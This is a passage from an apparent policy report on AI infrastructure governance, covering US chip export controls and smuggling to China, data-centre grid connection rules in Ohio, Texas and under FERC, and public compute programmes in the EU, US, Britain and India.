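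In January 2026, Congress and the Commerce Department moved in opposite directions within days of each other. On January 12, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to cloud access (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Three days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China. This reopened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called the two moves "mixed signals", which seems fair, since a Chinese company might get permission to own an H200 while Congress was trying to stop it from renting one.

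The Commerce Department was considering limits on rented chips by August, and a scandal at Nvidia then made the subject urgent. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after admitting to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. US officials have also accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang was back in the job by early December. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

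The timing may explain why BIS credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS remains legally responsible for the rule and will read the public comments due by January 19, 2027, decide on applications and investigate violations. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act to issue the rule without prior notice.

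### Smuggled chips and cancelled rentals

Restricted chips have reached China, but the number is disputed. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there, about seven times the capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site in December 2025.

Public trade records provide part of the evidence that AI servers reach China through other countries. Taiwan records where it ships its goods, whereas China records where its imports were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap alone proves little, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers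 that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars each, and only AI servers cost that much.

So the trade statistics are good evidence that AI servers are getting past the controls, but they can't establish the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which also relies on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. If they are right, the new requirement for five countries misses the main route, and enforcing the existing law would matter more than extending it.

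Vendors in Shenzhen sell the chips openly, and one told a reporter that Russians and Iranians also buy them, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Downing (2026) reported on November 9, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. The surge suggests that smugglers are not meeting demand.

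The rule had visible effects within days. Sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres with Chinese customers, and one told the marketplace GPU Mart that the rule was the reason. Data centres in Asia began looking for American tenants, and rental prices dipped. SemiAnalysis counted 12.58 billion dollars in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of this might have happened anyway. According to Downing, Nvidia was already requiring partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese a week before BIS published anything. Nvidia has since reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, although BIS will still grant export licences for them.

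### Chinese models and Chinese chips

The controls are meant to slow down Chinese AI, and cancelled contracts are only indirect evidence that they do. Unnamed sources told The Business Times, for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. This is a forecast from people with an interest in the outcome, but it suggests that one of China's best developers has no easy replacement for rented chips.

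China is developing replacements for restricted chips, and the US controls may be speeding this up. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's access in the short term but give its companies and provinces a shared, urgent reason to develop their own chips.

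It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first broad controls, so much of the effort would have happened anyway. The controls did change the behaviour of Chinese customers. A company that can buy an H100 has little reason to put up with a slower domestic chip and unfamiliar software, so blocking those sales sends customers to Huawei. But the United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, so Chinese chip designers have more customers than they would without the controls but fewer good factories to make their chips.

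Delaying China by a year or two matters much more if AI is about to become decisive for military or economic power than if the contest lasts for decades. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that export controls were important for preserving American technological, economic and military advantages in a historic period. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about the domestic industry that China will eventually have.

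### Looser sales, caps, location checks or a statute

Supporters of selling more chips to China argue that this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software and earn Nvidia money for research. The January 2026 policy is a compromise that allows sales under conditions published in the Federal Register. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. This cap is a weak limit on a popular chip because it rises with American sales. The sales also must not divert factory capacity from American orders, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

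The AI Diffusion Rule would have curbed both smuggling and rental by capping how many chips most countries could hold. But it set the same cap for countries of very different sizes and treated friendly governments with suspicion. The November rule instead bases restrictions on who uses the computing power. Most countries therefore avoid a quota, but BIS now has to identify the real customer, who may be behind several layers of companies.

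A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds must come from within about 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server there over fibre. This test would expose a smuggled chip as long as the owner could not tamper with the test or keep the chip offline. It would not identify who is renting a chip that has stayed where it is allowed to be.

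*House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists three bills as part of the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act centres on location checks. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block advanced chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines and would press allies to adopt the American restrictions. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on December 8 that the House could vote within the week.

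The defence bill is a convenient place to add other measures because Congress passes one every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water resources act and a forestry act. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposes adding chip measures to the bill, arguing that they would harm the American AI chip industry.

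Other critics make the economic case at more length. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that a law on remote access would hinder foreign adversaries, but predicts that it would also limit AI development in the United States. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns especially about harm to American makers of chipmaking equipment. It cites an April 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that controls impose "significant costs" on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. A supporter of the controls could accept that finding and still think the costs justified.

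Southeast Asian companies have a more specific grievance. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, warned in August that limits on remote use could mean more compliance work for the region's data centres. The final rule also puts these companies at a disadvantage at home, because a Malaysian operator has to apply for an export licence for chips that an American competitor in the same industrial park can receive without one. Governments in the region are under pressure too, since BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Southeast Asian companies and governments could understandably see this as the AI Diffusion Rule again, applied to fewer countries.

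### China's own export controls

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, the day after BIS released the text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). On October 16, the ministry had already proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the restrictions was to prevent misuse.

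Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The 2009 BIS opinion drew much the same line. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simpler procedure. These provisions matter because many of China's leading models are free to download. Although the proposal is still a draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

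### What would be hard to reverse

BIS could withdraw the November rule as easily as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and the 12,000,000 threshold will need revisiting soon because it takes so few new chips to reach it. TPP and the practice of judging a company by its parent's headquarters are proving more durable, having lasted through a change of president and several reversals of policy.

The commercial effects may also outlast the rules. An operator in Malaysia that has sold its B300s and lost its Chinese tenants won't automatically get them back if the US reverses its policy, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Chinese developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips would have to pay to switch again, and would have good reason to doubt that American supplies would last. After only a few weeks, neither effect is certain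 yet. If the chip measures in the defence bill become law, a future president who wants to sell more advanced chips to China may need the agreement of Congress. The House voted for tighter controls in January by a margin of 347 votes.

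## Power and land for data centres

Unlike AI chips, a data centre can't be shipped to another country if the rules change, and it depends on the power lines that reach it. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an energy body set up mainly by wealthy countries, projected that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The IEA expects slow grid connections to limit this growth, and says planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support.

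By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases, along with some unrelated items. In the United States, a township board or state utility commission can hold up a data centre project even when the federal government wants it built.

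### From farmland to a running data centre

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200-megawatt data centre on farmland outside Columbus, Ohio. That is roughly the capacity OpenAI's Abilene site had in December 2025. The local utility is AEP Ohio.

The developer first needs permission to use the land. In Ohio, cities zone their own territory, and townships or counties zone the rest. Local officials can refuse to rezone a farm, or can approve the change with limits on height and noise. In a township, residents can petition for a public vote on an approval. Courts can also undo approvals. Prince William County in Virginia rezoned about 2,000 acres for data centres in December 2023, and a judge voided the decision in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice.

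The next step is the grid study. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a guide for applicants, requires the developer to name a specific site that it owns, leases or has an option to buy, and to pay 100,000 dollars for a project this large. AEP Ohio then works out whether its lines can carry the load, which should take 45 days, or 60 if the regional grid needs upgrades. Before the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio had stopped connecting any new data centres in central Ohio because it lacked the capacity.

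If the study succeeds, the developer has 60 days to sign two contracts. A letter of agreement makes it responsible for construction costs, and an electric service agreement reserves the capacity. PJM, the regional grid operator, reviews the connection plan and decides which new transmission lines the region needs. A state siting board can refuse a certificate for a high-voltage line. FERC, the federal energy regulator, can reject the rates that transmission owners charge for it.

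The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) decides the retail terms. It can reject or change a tariff, which is the published list of prices and conditions that a utility must apply to every customer of a given type.

Other officials decide the tax terms. Ohio's Tax Credit Authority can exempt a large data centre's equipment from sales tax, and local governments can waive property tax on new buildings for up to 15 years. Refusing these tax breaks would not stop a project, but the sales-tax exemption is valuable because the owner buys new servers every few years. Ohio legislators voted to end the exemption in 2025, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal.

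### What a 200-megawatt customer owes in Ohio

If a utility builds lines for a data centre that never opens, or that uses half the power it asked for, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. AEP Ohio proposed special terms for data centres in May 2024, and two groups then offered rival settlements (PUCO, 2025). Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data business and a manufacturers' group backed one. AEP Ohio, the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other, which the commission adopted in July 2025.

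The tariff covers new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. AEP Ohio (2026), in its current tariff book, sets a minimum demand, which is the smallest amount of capacity it will bill for, however little the customer uses. For a customer that reserves C megawatts, where C is more than 75, the minimum is

M = 57.5 + (C − 75), but never more than 0.85 × C

For a 200-megawatt data centre (C = 200), the first part of the formula gives 182.5 megawatts and the cap gives 170, so the customer pays for at least 170 megawatts, or 85 per cent. The cap applies to every customer above about 117 megawatts. Smaller customers have a lower minimum percentage. A 50-megawatt data centre must pay for at least 36.25 megawatts, or 72.5 per cent.

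This minimum applies to the wires and not to the electricity itself, which Ohio customers can buy from competing suppliers. A site of this size would probably connect at transmission voltage, where AEP Ohio's fixed charges are only 26,800 dollars a month. Most of the bill for the wires would come from a separate charge per kilowatt for the transmission system. If that charge were 10 dollars per kilowatt a month, a round figure chosen only for illustration, the customer would owe at least

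170,000 kilowatts × 10 dollars = 1.7 million dollars a month

It would owe this even if its computers drew only 120 megawatts. Data centres that signed before the tariff have a 60 per cent minimum, so one with the same reservation and use would pay 1.2 million.

New customers can take up to four years to reach full capacity. With the slowest build-up that AEP Ohio allows, the payments would look like this:

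| Year of contract | Capacity reserved (MW) | Minimum billed (MW) | Minimum owed per year at 10 dollars per kW a month (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 130 | 110.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 160 | 136 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 180 | 153 | 18.4 |
| 5 to 12 | 200 | 170 | 20.4 |

The total comes to about 221 million dollars over twelve years.

A customer that cancels before the power is on, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on the connection. Once the power is on, the customer must pay the minimum charge until five years after the build-up period. It may then leave by paying another 36 months of minimum charges, about 61 million dollars in this example. Four years of build-up, five years of full service and three years of exit fees make twelve years, so a customer that leaves at the first opportunity pays about as much as one that stays to the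 end. A departing customer can reduce the exit fee if another data centre takes over up to a quarter of its capacity, but it may not sell that capacity at a profit.

Because it is harder to collect from a bankrupt customer, AEP Ohio requires a guarantee or collateral worth half the total minimum charges, about 111 million dollars in this example, unless the customer has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash. The collateral shrinks by a year's charges for every year of on-time payments. Here it would reach zero in the seventh year, with five years and 102 million dollars of payments remaining. If the company failed then and nobody took over the capacity, AEP Ohio's other customers could have to pay for much of the equipment built to serve it.

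Demand fell sharply once applicants had to make commitments. AEP Ohio had reported more than 30 gigawatts of interest. Developers paid for studies of about 13 gigawatts at 36 sites, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The utility presents the drop as evidence that the tariff screens out speculative projects. *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the tariff could drive developers to other states. Both effects are plausible, but they can't be told apart from the drop alone, because a developer leaves the queue whether it gives up a speculative request or moves to Indiana.

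The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects for a different reason. In *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025), it says the commission has approved discrimination against one kind of customer and set a precedent that could be applied to factories next. It also argues that AEP Ohio never produced solid evidence for its 30 gigawatts, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The consumer advocate defended the tariff in a brief of March 24, 2026, described in the Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The tariff was still in force in September.

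A data centre whose electricity supplier fails or becomes too expensive can switch to the default supply that AEP Ohio buys for households and other customers. A sudden extra 200 megawatts of demand could raise the price for all of them. A later order, announced in August (PUCO, 2026), requires data centres to give 180 days' notice before they switch. AEP Ohio will then buy their electricity separately and charge them the full cost.

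### Texas: connect, but disconnect in an emergency

By late 2025, developers had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large loads to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of these requests were duplicates, because a developer that wanted one data centre could apply to several utilities and build wherever it got power first.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. The customer must control its site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, put up financial security and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. This should make demand forecasts more accurate, though a wealthy developer can still reserve more power than it needs.

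The law also determines who loses power in an emergency. Large loads that connect after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator orders rolling blackouts, with exceptions for critical industrial and gas facilities. In a less severe shortage, the operator can require large customers with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce their use. It can also pay large customers to cut demand with at least a day's notice.

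A 200-megawatt data centre in Texas may get a connection sooner, but it has to plan for power interruptions. A training run can tolerate them because it can save its progress and resume the next morning, but a hospital that uses a model to transcribe notes can't wait. Most operators will rely on batteries and diesel generators, which adds cost and local pollution.

The law is in force, but much of its effect depends on rules from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The commission also has until the end of 2026 to review how it divides transmission costs. The existing method counts demand at one moment in each of four summer months. A customer that predicts those moments correctly and switches off avoids most of the charge, and other customers pay its share. AEP Ohio has closed similar discounts to new data centres.

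### The federal proceeding

The Texas grid is almost entirely outside FERC's authority because it has few links to other states. Elsewhere, the 1935 division between wholesale and retail sales makes a single policy covering both much harder. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to regulate the connection of large electricity users, and wanted those users to pay for all the grid upgrades they caused. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash".

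The June 2026 orders apply to the six regional operators under FERC's authority and to single-site loads of 50 megawatts or more on lines above 69 kilovolts. Each operator had to defend its current rules or propose new ones. The orders don't change any tariff themselves, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. FERC listed five subjects for reform:

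- faster studies, which White & Case report should take no more than 60 to 90 days
- clear agreements about who pays for upgrades
- rules for data centres beside a power plant
- new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their demand
- quicker studies of generators that serve a nearby data centre

The second item resembles AEP Ohio's tariff. The buyer of transmission service for a data centre, often its utility, would promise a minimum payment towards the grid's costs and back it with security. If the data centre never arrived, the buyer, not the region's other customers, would bear the loss. A guarantee the data centre had already given under a retail contract could count towards the security, so the data centre would not have to pay for the same protection twice.

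Consumer advocates from five states said the order for PJM did not settle how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). States still have the main tools for keeping these costs off household bills, and some have been slower than Ohio to use them.

The curtailment plan that FERC rejected in October would have given PJM a rule similar to the Texas one. FERC kept only two small pieces of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Howland reports that FERC thought the curtailment rules might be discriminatory and intrude on state authority. Texas could adopt such a rule in a single statute, but adopting one in PJM's territory may require the cooperation of more than a dozen states.

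In its November 16 proposal, PJM asks to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, Howland reports. This makes sense because a new plant near a data centre can reduce the need for new power lines. But a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, and FERC still has to decide whether to accept the proposal. One commissioner warned in June that FERC would use more of its authority "if our hand is forced".

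### Speed, private power and local refusals

Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated a heavy cost of delay, which is the first argument for connecting data centres faster. Delays also encourage developers to file duplicate requests, which slow the queue further. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to offer interruptible service during upgrades, so that a data centre beside a power plant need not wait for every line to be finished. But faster connections do not add electricity, so if data centres arrive before new power plants do, everyone competes for the same supply.

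Customers could instead bring their own power. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already offers 90-day studies to large loads that pair with new generation. This adds supply and puts most of the investment risk on the company that wants the power. The argument against this is that few such sites are fully independent of the grid. A data centre with its own gas turbines usually wants the grid as a backup, and FERC says it benefits from the grid's stability even when it draws no energy. FERC therefore wants these sites to pay for services such as restarting the grid after a blackout, with charges based on their full demand.

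Under AEP Ohio's terms, a 200-megawatt data centre with an 80-megawatt generator can reserve 120 megawatts from the grid instead of 200, which lowers the minimum demand it must pay for from 170 megawatts to 102. In return, it needs equipment that instantly cuts its load by 80 megawatts if the generator fails. Without this equipment, the grid would have to supply power that nobody had planned for.

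Local governments can also temporarily refuse all data centres. Such a moratorium gives a small planning office time to write rules on noise, water and diesel generators before it gets its first application, and zoning rules are much easier to change before construction than afterwards. Residents have good reason to want this, since they live near the building and most of its users don't. The project tracker Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of US projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. These figures use the developers' own valuations, and the projects may have had other problems too.

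When a local government refuses a data centre, the developer often just moves the project a short distance. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data centre. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer redesigned the project to use less water and pursued it outside the city, with electricity from the same regional utility. The local government also gives up tax revenue when it refuses a project. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centres supplied up to 31 per cent of local revenue in the five localities with the most established industry.

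### Do data centres raise household bills?

The strongest evidence that data centres raise household bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future. The independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction. Utilities pass these costs on, so households pay part of them even if a data centre pays the full cost of its own connection. AEP Ohio's tariff cannot prevent this because it covers only the cost of wires.

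By contrast, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A utility with spare capacity can spread the fixed cost of its lines and plants over more sales. The two findings are compatible because growth lowers prices while the system has spare capacity, and raises them once the next customer requires a new plant or bids up a scarce supply. PJM has reached the point where growth raises prices, and its experience is probably the better guide to what happens next in regions with many data centres.

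Virginia's audit commission found that data centres there were paying their full share of electricity costs in 2024, but estimated that unconstrained growth could add 14 to 37 dollars a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. The estimate depends heavily on how many of the proposed data centres open.

Forecasts can raise bills before anyone builds anything, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association reports in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) that commission staff found AEP Ohio had overstated its growth and counted some data-centre demand more than once. AEP Ohio accepted the corrected numbers. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department has urged PJM to track whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that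 it can charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

After missing its targets for spare capacity, PJM planned to start accepting offers for backstop power supplies on September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

### How long the chips, leases and lines last

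The parts of a data centre wear out at very different speeds. The table uses figures from the annual reports of Amazon and Meta, The Next Web's article on Big Tech's commitments, AEP Ohio's tariff, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rules and the Energy Department's 2023 account of the ageing grid.

| Asset or contract | Typical duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers and chips | 5 to 5.5 years | Amazon's and Meta's accounting in 2025 |
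| AEP Ohio contract | Up to 12 years at first | Four-year build-up plus eight years |
| Data-centre lease | Up to 30 years | Terms in the 3-trillion-dollar total |
| Nuclear plant | 40 years, with extensions of 20 | Federal operating licence |
| Transmission line | 50 to 80 years | Energy Department estimate |

Accounting lives are estimates of how long a chip will be worth running. An old chip may still work but cost more in electricity than its output is worth. A company that signs a 30-year lease is assuming it will want the building through about five replacements of the equipment. Some leases may let the tenant leave early, and a well-connected building has other uses. But if more efficient chips or models reduced the demand for electricity, the company would still owe the rent.

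AEP Ohio's customer commits for twelve years, but the transmission line may last another forty after that. PUCO can change the tariff for the next applicant, as it did for default supply in August, and Ohio's legislature can end the tax exemption. Neither can recover the cost of a line built for a customer that has met its obligations and left. Another business may use the power, particularly in a growing area such as central Ohio. If none does, the households and factories that remain on the system will keep paying for the line.

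## How governments share out public computing power

Companies build most large AI clusters for their own use or to rent out at market prices. University groups and small firms often can't afford enough time on them, so some governments buy computing power and share it out. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls this public compute. A government can own the machines, support a network of smaller centres, or pay part of users' bills at private cloud companies.

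The European Union runs one of the largest programmes through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body based in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with national governments. EuroHPC JU has chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it. It also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories", which private consortia would build and run.

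### What the AI factories offer

In January 2026, eight EuroHPC supercomputers were running with 30,324 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and another 27,104 were on the way, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). Most of the new chips were for JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. Ten of the 19 AI factories were still waiting for entirely new machines, and six were offering older ones in the meantime. France's Alice Recoque supercomputer is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

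EuroHPC JU puts the investment in the 19 AI factories at €2.6 billion. A figure of about €10 billion covers European supercomputing in general from 2021 to 2027.

Start-ups and other small companies can use the AI factories for free. Larger companies pay for what they use, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. Researchers and public bodies apply through a separate track, which is also free. EuroHPC JU accepts applicants from associated countries such as Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. It allocates only the EU's share of each machine, and the host countries allocate the rest.

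Companies choose among three access modes. The waiting times come from *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface.

| Access mode | GPU hours | How EuroHPC JU decides | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | A small trial | First come, first served | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 over one to three months | First come, first served | 4 working days |
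| Large Scale | More than 50,000 over up to a year | Evaluation after one of two monthly cut-off dates | 10 working days |

In its Playground mode, EuroHPC JU checks only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically suitable. This process is quick and hard to influence by lobbying, but a project of great public value gets no priority over one submitted earlier. EuroHPC JU compares proposals only in its Large Scale mode.

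### From application to machine time

Suppose a ten-person company in Lisbon wants to adapt a free model with 7 billion weights to draft hospital letters in Portuguese. It picks one supercomputer and applies online through EuroHPC JU's Fast Lane for the maximum of 50,000 GPU hours over three months. (One GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.) *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days and expert help from the chosen site. The company pays nothing, but afterwards it has to submit a report, credit the machine in any related publications and help publicise the results.

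If the company spreads its hours evenly over 90 days, it can keep

50,000 ÷ (90 × 24) ≈ 23 chips

running around the clock. It could instead use 256 chips for about eight days.

This is generous for adapting a model. Training 7 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of medical text takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, estimated at six per weight per token. That is roughly 290 GPU hours on chips like the H100, so the company could repeat the run about 170 times with different settings.

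A Fast Lane allocation is far too small to train a large model from scratch. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier would need about 4.2 million GPU hours, or 83 Fast Lane allocations. A Large Scale project of that size would occupy all 4,480 Nvidia Hopper chips in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 for about 39 days, and other users of those chips would have to wait.

### How the gigafactories would work

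The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created the legal basis for gigafactories in January, and EuroHPC JU invited bids in July. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe four medium sites and three large ones. Each medium site would open with the computing power of at least 25,000 H100s and eventually reach at least 75,000, while each large site would open with at least 40,000 and eventually reach at least 100,000.

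EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, with private investors providing most of the money. The EU and national governments would promise to buy computing time once the site is running, probably over about five years, but would not pay for construction. The EU's purchase can be at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it.

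This arrangement may buy less time than it seems to. Take a large site with €4 billion of computing equipment. The EU could spend up to €680 million there, or €1.36 billion with matching national money. But the operator also has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. If it needed to earn €7 billion over five years (an invented figure) and charged everyone the same rate, the public share would be

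1.36 ÷ 7 ≈ 19 per cent of the machine's time

The regulation also allowed the EU to pay for part of the equipment directly. Access would then have been proportional to each government's contribution, so the same €1.36 billion would have secured 34 per cent of access. But governments that buy computing time lose much less if a site never opens.

EuroHPC JU's governing board, which includes the European Commission and the participating countries, will choose the winners with advice from independent experts and a financial institution. It will judge technical quality, the likely effect on European AI and the soundness of the business plan. The board will also set the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time. Public bodies, small companies' innovation projects and companies' EU-funded research must get this time free. EuroHPC JU may also hold a competition for free computing time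 to develop advanced open models.

The AI gigafactory programme is running late. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) describes the plan in October 2025 as five sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and Interface expected the selection by the end of that year. Bids for the large sites were not due until December 3, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that national governments could finish their budget procedures. Before that delay, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) said the sites were to start operating within 18 months of a selection in early 2027.

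The programme's funding is uncertain too. The headline figure is €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which member states have not yet agreed.

### The American, British and Indian programmes

The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), Britain has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and India has the IndiaAI Mission. The figures for these programmes date from 2025 or earlier.

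| Programme | Capacity | Public money | Who may apply | Who chooses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About 57,000 GPUs running or on the way | €2.6 billion | Researchers, public bodies and companies | EuroHPC JU and host countries | Free, except for larger companies |
| US NAIRR pilot | Time on federal supercomputers, plus cloud credits from companies | Mostly existing agency budgets | Researchers, teachers and some small companies | National Science Foundation and partner agencies | Free |
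| British AIRR | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | £300 million at first | Researchers, public bodies and small companies | Science ministry and its research funding agency | Free |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs in private data centres | 104 billion rupees over five years, about 44 per cent of it for compute | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | A division of the electronics ministry | About 65 rupees per GPU hour |

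In 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation started a much cheaper pilot in January 2024, relying partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Reviewers consider whether a project fits the pilot's research themes and needs the resources its applicants request. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version.

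Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), gave priority to the government's AI safety institute, so public computing power there also supports state testing of AI models. In 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

Private cloud companies own most of the machines India uses. They compete to offer a low price, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. The Lisbon company's 50,000 hours would cost an Indian start-up about 3.3 million rupees, or less than 40,000 dollars. Charging a fee discourages people from asking for time they don't need, but it also excludes some people who need it. India treats companies building national AI models separately. One of them, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months, about 360 times the Fast Lane limit.

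### Public machines beside a private cluster

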